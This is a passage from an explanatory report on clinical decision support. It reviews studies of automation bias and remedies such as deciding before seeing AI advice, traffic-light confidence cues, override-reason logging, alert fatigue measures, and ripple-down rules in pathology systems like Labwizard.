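*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) measured both rates directly. The experiment randomly assigned 240 student teachers at a Chinese university to decide before seeing an AI's recommendation, decide after seeing it, or work without AI. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation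 treated the silence as a lack of engagement and proposed calling on pupils at random.

Half the recommendations were misleading. Students who decided before seeing the recommendation copied both parts of a misleading one 25.8 per cent of the time, compared with 46.8 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first. When the recommendation was right, the two groups matched it about equally often (65.2 and 66.2 per cent). Students who decided first still changed a right answer to a wrong one in about 10 per cent of cases with misleading advice.

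The result for right advice is less reassuring than it looks. The confidence interval is wide enough to include a loss of about 12 percentage points, and Yan did not design the experiment to show that the groups were equivalent. This matters because most useful advisers are right far more than half the time. Let *w* be the share of advice that is wrong and *d* the loss of accuracy, in points, when the advice is right. Students who decided first were 16.2 points more accurate when the advice was wrong, so deciding first improves accuracy overall if

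16.2*w* > *d*(1 − *w*).

With the observed loss of one point, the remedy has a net benefit if more than about 6 per cent of the advice is wrong. If the loss were 12 points, more than about 43 per cent of the advice would have to be wrong.

Yan did not publicly preregister the analysis plan, and a panel of seven experts decided which answers counted as correct. Yan also prompted the advice-first group to reread each scenario, which should have helped that group if anything. This makes it fairly convincing that, for this task, deciding before seeing the advice helped when the advice was misleading.

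*AI Watchdog* (2026), however, cites an experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The experiment had 373 participants and concerned the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Emergency medicine raises a different difficulty, because people under time pressure may balance accuracy and speed better when they see recommendations before making a first decision, according to evidence cited in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025).

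### Heart sounds and a failing AI

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, of what physicians do when an AI adviser deteriorates. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and 0. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent. Only 12.5 per cent volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5 per cent said so when asked directly.

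One group made its own judgement before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve performance. In the final block, the group scored 52 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

The researchers call their results initial evidence. Neely notes that the study tested a single diagnostic skill in a laboratory, that 38 per cent of the participants were still in training, and that the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. The 13-point gap is also based on a small number of physicians, and Neely reports no margin of error for it.

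In the final block, the AI became wrong every time and the researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, so the physicians may have done worse partly because the sounds were harder to classify. Deciding first may not have helped because a poor first judgement offers no protection against wrong advice. That doesn't explain why the group that decided first did worse than the other group, though chance may have contributed to the difference.

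The study gives little reason to think that deciding first is generally harmful. But it is evidence against relying on this practice to expose a failing system, because most of the physicians didn't report the failure even when asked.

### Displaying confidence and accuracy

A doctor who knows how reliable an adviser is can decide how carefully to check its advice. If the invented hospital's screen showed only that 40 per cent of flags are right, the doctor would know how much to trust flags in general but not which ones to doubt.

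Suppose instead that the adviser marks 80 of its 200 flags as strong and 120 as weak, and that 60 of the strong flags and 20 of the weak ones are right. A doctor who knew nothing else should cancel a strongly flagged order if a missed harm is more than a third as bad as a needless stop, but a weakly flagged order only if it is more than five times as bad. The marks therefore help her separate right flags from wrong ones, provided the adviser assigns them accurately.

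In the meal experiment, showing the AI's confidence alongside the explanation had no detectable effect beyond that of the explanation alone. A trial by Qazi and colleagues had a better result with a nudge, a change to the screen that influences people without restricting their choices. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

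Physicians in the control group saw only the recommendations. According to the trial's registration, the others also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test cases. The second was a traffic light for each recommendation, based on three language models' average confidence in it. The light was red if that average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that accuracy but below 100 per cent, and green only at 100 per cent.

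Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those without it (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be very small or quite large. Qazi and colleagues posted the results as a preprint in June 2026, before peer review. They had planned to enrol about 50 physicians, and the abstract doesn't explain the increase to 72.

The trial was registered to test whether the nudge reduces acceptance of wrong recommendations, but the reported score combines all six cases. If the nudge had no effect on the three cases with correct advice, the gain on the three with errors would be about 15 points. But green lights may have encouraged physicians to follow correct advice, or red lights may have discouraged them from following some of it. The combined score can't show how often physicians accepted either kind of advice. The trial also tested the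 two cues only together, so it is unclear whether the general accuracy figure added anything to the traffic light.

The traffic light may work less well outside the trial. Other models can easily spot a planted error if they would have answered the case correctly themselves. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make the same one and approve the recommendation. The registration lists GPT-5.1, the model behind the recommendations, among the three that rated them. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which discusses clinicians and language models, argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. The same applies when one language model checks another.

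### Explanations a person can check

Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely study each explanation meant to help them spot wrong advice, and often take its mere presence as a sign that the system is competent. Quan and Chin (2026) report in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* that some studies found explanations helped people rely on advice more appropriately, but many found little effect on accuracy, and others found that explanations made people follow wrong advice more often.

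These results make more sense if people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes this account and tests it by having people solve mazes with a simulated AI. According to *AI Watchdog*, the five studies had 731 participants, and explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone.

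A route drawn through a maze is easy to check, because following it takes less effort than finding it. Many medical explanations are harder to check. If a program reports that kidney function contributed 12 per cent to a patient's risk score, a doctor may have to work out the risk herself to tell whether that figure is reasonable. But when Color's cancer system gave a 55-year-old patient's age as 62, a link to the patient's date of birth would have let the doctor find the mistake in seconds.

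The same account helps explain how cognitive forcing might work. A doctor who has already reached her own diagnosis has done much of the work needed to check the program's, so comparing the two takes little extra effort. This also suggests that an explanation should point to evidence she can inspect, because a well-written argument that cites nothing may only make a wrong answer more convincing.

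### Deliberate delay

A delay should give people time to form their own answer, which they can then compare with the advice. In the meal experiment, people in the delay condition saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image. The experiment supports the three forcing designs as a group but doesn't show that waiting works by itself. People can also spend the wait thinking about something else.

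Another remedy is to give people longer to decide after the advice appears, but its effects are hard to interpret. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, criticises an experiment on decision time because it used disagreement with the AI as the only sign that people had adjusted their answers. Someone who agrees with the AI may have started from its answer and adjusted too little, or may have decided to defer unless there was a clear reason not to. More time might help only in the first case. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues switched to a wrong answer as often without a countdown as with one.

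Delay also takes up doctors' time. A 30-second wait before each of the invented hospital's 1,000 prescriptions would add up to more than eight hours. A wait before only the 200 flagged orders would still take 100 minutes, and a doctor could probably use that time better by opening the files of patients whose orders carried doubtful flags.

### Training and warnings

Training can teach people how AI systems fail or give them a general method for questioning their own judgement. Medical schools tried the second approach before language models existed, with mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental-health professionals trained to recognise reasoning errors made fewer mistakes in written cases about bipolar disorder in children. But Sherbino and colleagues found in 2014 that training medical students in cognitive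 forcing did not reduce their diagnostic errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites the 2014 trial as a failure of cognitive forcing. The trial is better evidence about training, because the students had to remember to apply the method themselves, which is unnecessary when software requires a decision before showing its advice.

There is little evidence on training people to use AI. In the earlier trial by Qazi's group, planted errors lowered the scores of physicians trained to use AI. That trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the damage. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that combined a lecture on AI's limitations with diagnostic practice using a chatbot, and notes that little research has tested automation bias in medical students at this stage.

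Warnings are a much shorter form of training. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in a medical context and found that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's biases. But a warning that applies equally to every recommendation doesn't help people identify the wrong ones, and it could easily make them suspicious of all of them. Practice on cases with known answers might help more, since people could learn which kinds of advice tend to be wrong. This would fit Berger and colleagues' finding that explanations were associated with better results when participants also learned the correct answers.

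### When each remedy has support

Deciding before seeing the advice is best supported when the person can reach a sound judgement alone, has time to do so, and will receive wrong advice fairly often. Programs that critique a plan already work this way, because the doctor writes her prescription before any flag appears. Deciding first adds more work when the program would otherwise spare her from reaching a decision herself, as in a consultation. If the hospital stores her first decision, it can later see what the advice changed.

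The evidence for displaying a system's confidence comes largely from one preprint, and the case for doing so depends on whether low confidence coincides with the system's mistakes. A hospital can check this on past cases with known outcomes before it introduces a traffic-light display. Evidence supports explanations when checking them is quicker than doing the task. Warnings have some experimental support, while longer training has helped in some tests with written cases and failed in others. Delay has no clear support except as one of several forcing designs.

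Hospitals still need to monitor the adviser even if they adopt these remedies. A doctor sees only her own cases, while a hospital can look for a rise in errors across thousands. Neely also recommends planting known errors among the cases people review and measuring how many they catch. The hospital should use invented orders, so that no patient is at risk, and should include correct advice too, because otherwise a doctor who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score.

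## Recording decisions and overrides

A hospital knows the right answers to the made-up orders it plants as tests, but for real orders it has to rely on what its software recorded when the doctor decided, which may be little more than a click.

An advisory system for trauma teams at the Alfred, a hospital in Melbourne, ran for more than ten years but left almost nothing to learn from. *Improving time-critical, real-time, knowledge-based clinical decision support systems through usage data analytics* (Florescu, Burstein and Fitzgerald, 2018) describes how the system took readings from the equipment around a patient, applied its algorithms and prompted the team about what to do. In a trial, it increased the share of resuscitations with no errors in the first 30 minutes. But it printed its record of each case on a sheet that went into the patient's file, so nobody could search the records for,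 say, a prompt that teams kept ignoring.

### Contents of a decision record

Florescu and colleagues want a decision-support system to store what the user entered, the advice, the decision, the outcome, the time of each event, the version of every connected system and, where possible, the user's identity. To find out how the advice affected the decision, a hospital also needs the user's first judgement, her reason and the time she took.

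| Field | What the hospital can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| The case as the person saw it | Whether she had the facts she needed |
| Version of the knowledge base and software | Which rule she was responding to, if someone has since changed it |
| The advice, or the fact that there was none | Whether she rejected a warning or never received one |
| Her judgement before the advice, if she gave one | Whether the advice changed anything |
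| The final decision | Whether she did what she clicked |
| The reason | Whether she thought the rule was wrong or only unsuitable for this patient |
| The time spent | Whether she could have read the advice |
| The later outcome | Whether the patient came to harm |

A patient's file keeps changing, so a hospital can't open it a year later and see what the doctor saw when prescribing. A kidney test that arrived an hour after the prescription would look like a warning the doctor had ignored. Screens change too, and hospitals don't consistently record the changes. Partly for that reason, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, couldn't assess how the layout of a list affected doctors' choices.

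*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* describes an accident that shows why a log should record which version of an alert appeared. An American health system had an alert for anaesthetists about patients taking monoamine oxidase inhibitors, which can interact dangerously with drugs used in anaesthesia. Someone changed it to fire for every adult so that it would be easier to take a screenshot, and the change reached the live system by mistake. The alert appeared in 2,042 patient encounters in the four hours before the team fixed it. It now appears in about 1.5 a day, so those four hours produced nearly four years' worth of alerts. If the log named the alert but not its version, an analyst could mistake them for serious warnings that doctors had dismissed.

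Recording the doctor's first judgement makes it possible to see how much the adviser contributed. Under the re-examination policy, the invented doctor stops 90 flagged orders. She had decided to stop 62 of them before she saw a flag, so the adviser changed her mind about only 28 orders, 18 of which were harmful. A hospital that stored only her final decisions might credit the adviser with all 90.

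### When a click is not a decision

In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how primary-care doctors responded to an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. The alert appeared when a doctor opened the patient's chart, and the doctor couldn't continue without accepting it, postponing it to the next visit, or overriding it and giving a reason. Doctors overrode 59.6 per cent of the 1,243 alerts and postponed 14.6 per cent. Postponing required no reason, so some doctors may have done it just to dismiss the alert.

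Accepting the alert only placed the recommended orders in a basket, and the doctor still had to sign them. Doctors signed about a third of the blood tests in the basket, none of the requests for a kidney specialist's opinion, and between 12 and 39 per cent of the drug orders, depending on the drug and whether it was new to the patient. A log that recorded only acceptances would have counted all of these orders, signed or not, as advice followed.

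Doctors who saw the alerts placed and signed orders in line with the advice in 49.9 per cent of cases, compared with 34.6 per cent for doctors who didn't see them. Some doctors apparently dismissed the alert and then followed its advice elsewhere in the software, so a log of responses to the alert alone would have wrongly counted those cases as overrides.

In four cases, the doctor seems to have signed a drug order by mistake. In one of them, the record showed that the doctor had accepted good advice and ordered losartan, a blood-pressure drug. The patient then found the drug on a visit summary and wrote to say that they had never taken it. The doctor replied that it might have been a misunderstanding.

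### Override rates and error rates

The invented doctor's 1,000 decisions under the re-examination policy look like this:

| | Harmful orders | Safe orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag accepted, order stopped | 74 | 16 | 90 |
| Flag overridden, order goes ahead | 6 | 104 | 110 |
| No flag, order stopped | 14 | 39 | 53 |
| No flag, order goes ahead | 6 | 741 | 747 |

The invented doctor overrides 110 of the 200 flags, or 55 per cent. Of those overrides, 104 are right, so the high rate doesn't mean she is careless. She is wrong more often when she accepts a flag (16 times in 90) than when she overrides one (six times in 110). A doctor who never made a mistake would override all 120 wrong flags, a rate of 60 per cent. A doctor who overrode 110 flags at random would have the same 55 per cent rate as the invented doctor, but about 44 of her overrides would let a harmful order through.

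If the software asks for a reason only after an override, the hospital collects reasons for 110 decisions, six of which are errors. It collects none for the other 890 decisions, which include 61 errors. Forty-five of those 61 errors involve unflagged orders, where the doctor had no advice to override.

Real alerts show the same gap between overrides and errors. In 2014 Karen Nanji and colleagues reported that prescribers in outpatient care had overridden 82,889 of 157,483 medication alerts (52.6 per cent). The researchers reviewed the patients' charts for 600 of the overrides and judged an average of 53 per cent appropriate. Prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney-function alerts at almost the same rate (77.4 and 78.0 per cent), but the researchers judged 92 per cent of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12 per cent of the kidney ones. A hospital that looked only at override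 rates would treat the two kinds of alert alike, but it should probably make the allergy alerts more selective and find out why prescribers dismiss the kidney alerts.

These ratings depend on who makes them and what criteria they use. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports almost the same override rate for kidney alerts (78.2 per cent), but its reviewers rated 29.4 per cent of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. Across the 23 studies that Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the share of overrides rated appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 per cent. Reviewers also work from the chart, which may omit things the doctor knew about the patient.

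Hospitals rarely examine accepted alerts as closely, though many may be wrong too. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 382 alerts about 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and found only 28 clinically relevant. Doctors did not override 182 of the alerts, so at least 154 of those were not clinically relevant.

### Alert fatigue

Researchers often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, in which too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones, lead people to dismiss alerts whether or not they matter for the patient. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews for a way to tell whether fatigue is present. Only one review gave a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides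 were appropriate, and two reported how long people took to respond.

The number of alerts is a poor measure of how tired prescribers are of them. According to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, the university hospital in Leuven issued 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions over two years, fewer than one for every 100 prescriptions. Prescribers still overrode 88.2 per cent of them, although they may have been tired of other kinds of alert.

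The right remedy for overrides depends on their cause. Ray and colleagues argue that similar override rates for all kinds of alert would point to fatigue, and more selective alerts might then help. If doctors wrongly dismiss one kind of alert, they may be underestimating that danger, and a clearer warning could help more than fewer warnings. The outpatient figures from Nanji's group are inconclusive. Prescribers dismissed allergy and kidney alerts equally often, which is consistent with fatigue, but the lower overall rate means they dismissed some other kinds less often.

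Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a statistically significant and lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses, measured against an earlier baseline and after allowing for other causes. The invented doctor responds appropriately to 178 of the 200 flags, or 89 per cent. If fatigue led her to dismiss 110 flags at random, she would respond appropriately to only about 102, or 51 per cent. The proposed measure would show this fall, but her override rate would stay at 55 per cent. But someone would have to judge whether each response was appropriate, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the definition still needs testing.

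### Ten sites and 177 reasons

Many hospitals ask doctors who override an alert to choose a reason from a list. Wright and colleagues collected the lists that ten American sites used in 2016 for alerts about drug interactions. The lists ranged from three reasons to 100, with 177 different reasons in total. They also collected counts from more than three million alerts, 91 per cent of which prescribers overrode.

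Half of those reasons (89) were unrelated to drug interactions, usually because a site used one list for every kind of medication alert. For example, a doctor who was warned about a drug interaction could give as a reason that the patient was not pregnant. Prescribers chose irrelevant reasons 84,911 times.

Wright and colleagues sorted the reasons into 12 categories. Three accounted for 78 per cent of the recorded reasons: the prescriber would monitor the patient or take precautions, considered the interaction clinically unimportant, or thought the benefit outweighed the risk. These totals partly reflect differences between the sites, so they should not be read as a survey of doctors' thinking. One site supplied two-thirds of the recorded reasons because it had by far the most alerts and required a reason for every override. Only five of the ten sites offered any reason in the most common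 category, so doctors elsewhere who intended to monitor a patient had to choose something else or leave the field blank. At the eight sites where reasons were optional, prescribers gave one for about 37 per cent of overrides.

In about 12,000 of the overrides, prescribers indicated that they agreed with the alert, for example by promising to stop the other drug. Some systems didn't let them stop that drug from within the alert, so they had to override the warning to follow it. In another 53,000 cases, prescribers gave a reason that placed responsibility elsewhere, for example with a pharmacist or a treatment plan, though the software didn't necessarily notify the pharmacist.

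"Will monitor" also recorded only an intention. The doctor usually had to leave the alert and order the monitoring separately, so the hospital would have to check her later orders to find out whether she did.

### A standard list of reasons

Hospitals can't easily compare their overrides when each site writes its own list of reasons. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality funded work on a common classification. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, built it from 30 articles and 150 reasons supplied by six organisations. "PC CDS" stands for patient-centred clinical decision support, and the classification covers both patients and clinicians who decline advice. It has six domains, divided into 28 narrower categories. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for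 Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, added short wordings that a screen could display.

| Domain | Example of wording |
|---|---|
| The advice doesn't apply to the patient | Already performed |
| The advice came at the wrong time or to the wrong person | Not my role |
| The recipient disputes the evidence | Outdated evidence |
| The recipient is concerned about health outcomes | Benefits outweigh risks |
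| The advice conflicts with the patient's preferences or values | Patient prefers alternative |
| The advice is inconvenient or not feasible | Too expensive for patient |

The right fix depends on the kind of reason doctors give for overriding an alert. If many choose "Outdated evidence", someone should check the guideline. If many choose "Not my role", the rule may be sound, but the alert is going to the wrong people.

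The categories are too broad to show how to rewrite a rule. A doctor who keeps a diabetic patient on a steroid because of acute pain would choose "Benefits outweigh risks". The hospital could then count her with others who gave that reason, but the rule's editor wouldn't learn that it needs an exception for short courses of steroids. Some of the 2025 wordings have blanks for such detail, and developers fill them in for each alert before doctors see it.

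Boxwala and colleagues revised the wordings after interviews with four specialists and a review by an expert workgroup. They recommend pilot tests in several health systems. The categories also need permanent codes before different hospitals' software can exchange them. The report suggests registering them with HL7, a standards organisation for health data, and later proposing them for SNOMED CT, a widely used clinical vocabulary.

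### Comments in real time

Doctors can explain an override in their own words, but many don't. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital typed a reason for only 0.6 per cent of overrides.

Mass General Brigham in Boston and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville have had more success with alerts that don't concern medication orders. *Real-Time User Feedback* reports that such alerts appeared about 47 million times between January 2019 and June 2022, and that clinicians left 623,270 comments when they overrode them. Each night, software runs the day's comments through a "Cranky Comment Algorithm", and staff review the results every working day. Users can also click a smiling, neutral or frowning face on an alert and type a message, which reaches the team at once. The team received only 2,639 of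 these messages, but they included the complaints that exposed the faulty anaesthesia alert. A frown without a message didn't help, because the team couldn't tell what was wrong.

One alert warned anaesthetists when a patient about to have heart bypass surgery hadn't received a beta blocker. A user replied that the patient "already received beta blocker". The patient had taken carvedilol twice in the previous 24 hours, but the alert's list of beta blockers didn't include it. The comment led the team to add carvedilol, after which the alert fired 97 per cent less often. A count of overrides would have revealed that anaesthetists were dismissing the alert, but not why. The paper's cases were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often a comment leads to a repair.

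Users can also misunderstand what a comment box is for. Some entered their passwords, and the team had to build a filter to keep these out of its emails. Others wrote messages such as "implant is MRI compatible", apparently expecting the staff who run the scanner to read them. The software didn't pass these comments on to them, and the alert team saw the comments only the next day.

### Hurried and mistaken reasons

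A doctor in the middle of an order usually wants to close the alert, and any answer will do that. Wright and colleagues cite earlier studies in which doctors who had to type a reason often entered a space or random characters. One comment in Samal's study reads "x". When there is a list, people may choose whatever is at the top. The irrelevant reasons at Wright's ten sites are probably a sign of this, but a random choice that happens to be plausible can't be detected, so the extent of the problem is unknown. Doctors can also avoid the list's specific answers by choosing "other". In Samal's study, they chose it for 81 of the 742 overrides.

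Recording how long a doctor takes to override an alert would reveal some reasons that were chosen carelessly. A doctor who dismisses an alert and picks a reason within a second can't have read the alert and the reason. A longer time is weak evidence that she read them, because she may have been on the telephone.

A doctor can also sincerely give a mistaken reason. In one intensive-care study, reviewers examined overrides that prescribers had explained as "inaccurate warning". They judged 40 of the 48 overrides of allergy alerts appropriate, but none of the 15 for interaction alerts. Switching off every alert that prescribers called inaccurate would have removed sound warnings along with bad ones.

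Shorter lists of reasons that fit each alert should help, as Wright and colleagues recommend. It is harder to decide whether to require a reason. A compulsory field ensures that every override has an entry but encourages careless answers. If the field is optional, some doctors will leave it blank, and those who do answer may not be typical.

### Records used to judge staff

Wright and colleagues give four purposes for collecting doctors' reasons for overriding alerts. Hospitals want evidence that the doctor knew of the danger, in case the patient is harmed or sues. They may want to inform the pharmacist, or to make the doctor reconsider by requiring her to justify the override. They also want to improve the alerts.

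These purposes can conflict. Recording "inaccurate warning" helps the person who maintains the alert, but a doctor who imagines a lawyer reading the record may prefer "will monitor". Boxwala and colleagues add that patients may read the reasons too, since they increasingly have access to their records. Wright and colleagues did not test whether fear of blame changes what doctors record, but it probably does.

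The same records make it easy to rank people. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, sampled overrides from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. Penda's managers in Nairobi ranked clinicians by their unresolved red alerts. Florescu and colleagues want to record users' identities partly so analysts can find problems with individual users.

Suppose the invented hospital ranked its doctors by override rate. The doctor could lower her rate and improve her ranking by accepting 20 more flags without reading them. Since 104 of the 110 flags she now overrides are wrong, she would stop about 19 safe orders and about one harmful one.

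Removing names from the records would reduce the temptation to rank people, but it would also make the alerts harder to repair. The teams in Boston and Nashville often need to ask the person who left a comment what happened, and they report that users are often grateful to hear from them. A hospital could show the names to the staff who maintain its alerts but not to the managers who appraise doctors. If it still wanted to assess a doctor's overrides, it would have to review a sample of her patients' charts, as Nanji's group did, and include alerts she accepted.

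## Turning expert corrections into rules

If a doctor overrides a warning and records that the steroid was only a three-day course, the system will keep giving the same warning unless somebody changes the rule. In early expert systems, this was the job of a knowledge engineer, a programmer who questioned the expert and wrote rules on her behalf.

### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Knowledge engineers interviewed experts, had them sort cards and analysed what they said while they worked. Many experts had no time for this, and even willing ones couldn't state everything they knew. Builders of expert systems called the problem the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

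*Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) traces Ripple Down Rules, one way to turn expert corrections into rules, back to Garvan ES1, an Australian program that added comments to blood-test reports for general practitioners. Garvan ES1 was one of the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use. Its staff maintained it from 1984 until at least 1989 and found the work frustrating. A rule that gives a wrong comment for one patient may have given hundreds of correct comments before, so an engineer who edits the rule has to check that those comments don't change. This checking takes longer as the number of rules grows.

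Paul Compton and his colleagues noticed that the pathologists justified their conclusions rather than explaining how they reached them, and that the justification depended on the context. For example, a pathologist justifying a diagnosis of an underactive thyroid might point to one result when the alternative is a healthy thyroid and a different one when it is pituitary disease. An interviewer who asks for the general rule is therefore asking for something the pathologist may never use.

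### Ripple-down rules

Compton and Jansen's method, published in 1988, asks the expert only for justifications of this kind, one case at a time.

1. The knowledge base starts with a single rule that is always true and gives the commonest conclusion. In a pathology laboratory, this is usually "no comment".
2. For each case, the program starts at that rule and works down. If a rule is true, the program tries the exceptions to it. If a rule is false, the program tries the next alternative, if there is one. The last true rule supplies the conclusion.
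3. The expert reads the case and the conclusion. If she agrees, nothing changes.
4. If she disagrees, she enters the right conclusion. The program shows her the cornerstone case of the faulty rule, which is the case that led someone to write it.
5. She picks one or more features that distinguish the new case from the cornerstone case.
6. The program turns those features into the condition of a new rule and attaches it at the point where its search ended. It stores the new case as the new rule's cornerstone. It never edits or deletes an old rule.

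In an invented example, a laboratory measures two hormones: thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), which the pituitary gland releases to stimulate the thyroid, and thyroxine, which the thyroid releases. The normal ranges are 0.4 to 4 for TSH and 10 to 20 for thyroxine. Patient A had a TSH of 18 and a thyroxine of 7, and the pathologist wrote rule 1 for her: if TSH is above 4, report an underactive thyroid.

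Patient B has a TSH of 7 and a thyroxine of 14. Rule 1 fires, but the pathologist thinks the result is borderline and wants the test repeated in three months. The program shows her patient A. She picks the difference that matters to her, B's normal thyroxine, and this becomes rule 2.

Patient C has a TSH of 6 and a thyroxine of 15, so the program recommends a repeat test. But C already takes thyroxine tablets, and the pathologist wants to say that the dose may be too low. The relevant difference between B and C is the tablets, and this difference is the basis for rule 3.

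| Rule | When the program tries it | Condition | Comment on the report | Cornerstone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always | None | No comment | None |
| 1 | After rule 0 | TSH above 4 | Underactive thyroid | A |
| 2 | Only if rule 1 is true | Thyroxine normal | Borderline, repeat in three months | B |
| 3 | Only if rule 2 is true | Takes thyroxine tablets | Dose may be too low | C |

Rule 3 would be wrong for most patients if it were used by itself, because most people who take thyroxine are on the right dose. It is safe here because the program reaches it only in cases where rule 2 would otherwise have given the comment. A patient on thyroxine with a normal TSH still gets no comment, so the pathologist didn't have to think about such patients when she wrote the rule.

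The method also preserves B's comment, because B takes no tablets. But it protects only the stored cases. Suppose the pathologist had earlier approved the "repeat in three months" comment for 50 other patients. The program would not have stored their cases, because none led to a new rule. If some of those patients took thyroxine, rule 3 would now change their comments without warning her.

Because each correction is local, the pathologist also has to repeat some corrections. Patient D takes thyroxine tablets and has a TSH of 20 and a thyroxine of 7. Rule 1 is true and rule 2 is false, so the program reports an underactive thyroid without reaching rule 3. The pathologist has to make almost the same correction again, this time by comparing D with A.

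### Reports that need several comments

This version allows only one conclusion per case, but a blood report may need one comment on the thyroid and another on the kidneys. To give both, the pathologist would have to write a combined comment for every pairing. In multiple-classification ripple-down rules, a variant from the mid-1990s, the system checks every exception to every rule that fits the case. The last rule that fits on each path adds a comment, so one report can include several.

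The expert can still add an exception that replaces a wrong comment, but she can now also add a stopping rule, which suppresses the comment without replacing it, or add a missing comment through a new rule at the top of the tree. Every stored case might reach a rule at the top, so the program shows her a cornerstone case that wrongly satisfies the new rule, and she adds a condition to exclude it. She repeats this until no such case is left. In simulations and practical tests, experts usually needed to see only two or three cases.

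More than one rule can also produce the same wrong comment. In an example of Richards's, two rules identify a toad as a frog, one because it croaks and the other because it eats flies, and the expert has to correct both. Commercial versions add her exception to every rule that would make the same mistake, so she only has to correct it once.

### PEIRS and Labwizard

PEIRS, the first ripple-down system in routine use, began interpreting chemical pathology reports around 1990. A staff pathologist added more than 950 rules in nine months as part of his normal duties, without programming skills or a knowledge engineer. The rules covered thyroid tests, arterial blood gases and some other groups of tests. PEIRS didn't cover more because it used the single-conclusion version, which required duplicated work for reports that needed several comments.

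Its commercial successor is Labwizard, from Pacific Knowledge Systems. In 2006, Compton and three co-authors published data from one laboratory that had used it for 29 months. In that time, the system interpreted over 6 million cases, and the pathologists added over 16,000 rules, at 77 seconds a rule. They edited fewer than 1.5 per cent of the reports.

At 77 seconds each, adding 16,000 rules takes about 340 hours, or roughly 12 hours a month. That is very little time for a knowledge base of this size, and the laboratory got about 375 interpreted cases for each rule. According to Richards, adding a rule took no longer as the knowledge base grew, even when it held thousands of rules. This is strong evidence that the method removed the bottleneck in Garvan ES1, at least for laboratory reports. By 2009, 14 laboratories had built about 100 knowledge bases with Labwizard, and the system had processed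 about 30 million reports.

The evidence that the comments were right is weaker. The 2006 paper was written by people with a financial interest in the product. "Correct" also meant acceptable to the pathologist, so the edit rate, like PUFF's test results, measures only agreement with an expert. If a pathologist misunderstood a test, her rules would repeat the misunderstanding in every report, and she would have no reason to edit the reports.

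The number of rules in a knowledge base seems to depend heavily on the pathologists who write them. Two laboratories built Labwizard knowledge bases for the same subject, but one wrote about nine times as many rules as the other. The tests at the laboratory with more rules can hardly have been nine times as complicated, so its pathologists probably wanted more detailed comments, or comments tailored to more kinds of patient. A laboratory that bought another's rules would therefore also be adopting that laboratory's preferences about comments.

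### Reports that nobody checks

Once a laboratory is satisfied with a kind of report, it can also let Labwizard send out those reports without showing them to a pathologist first. This is called auto-validation, and over 80 per cent of reports soon went out this way.

Richards praises the system because the general practitioner receives a report reviewed by two experts, one human and one machine. With auto-validation, a pathologist reads only a minority of the reports, so the machine alone reviews the rest. The comment is still advice to the general practitioner, who decides about treatment, but she is less able than a pathologist to notice when it is wrong.

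Auto-validation also removes the source of new rules, because the method learns only when an expert rejects a conclusion. If a new drug starts to distort a test, the unchecked reports will all carry the old comment and nobody will correct it. Auto-validation also makes the edit rate harder to interpret. If a laboratory reads only a fifth of its reports and edits 1.5 per cent of the total, it has edited 7.5 per cent of the reports it read.

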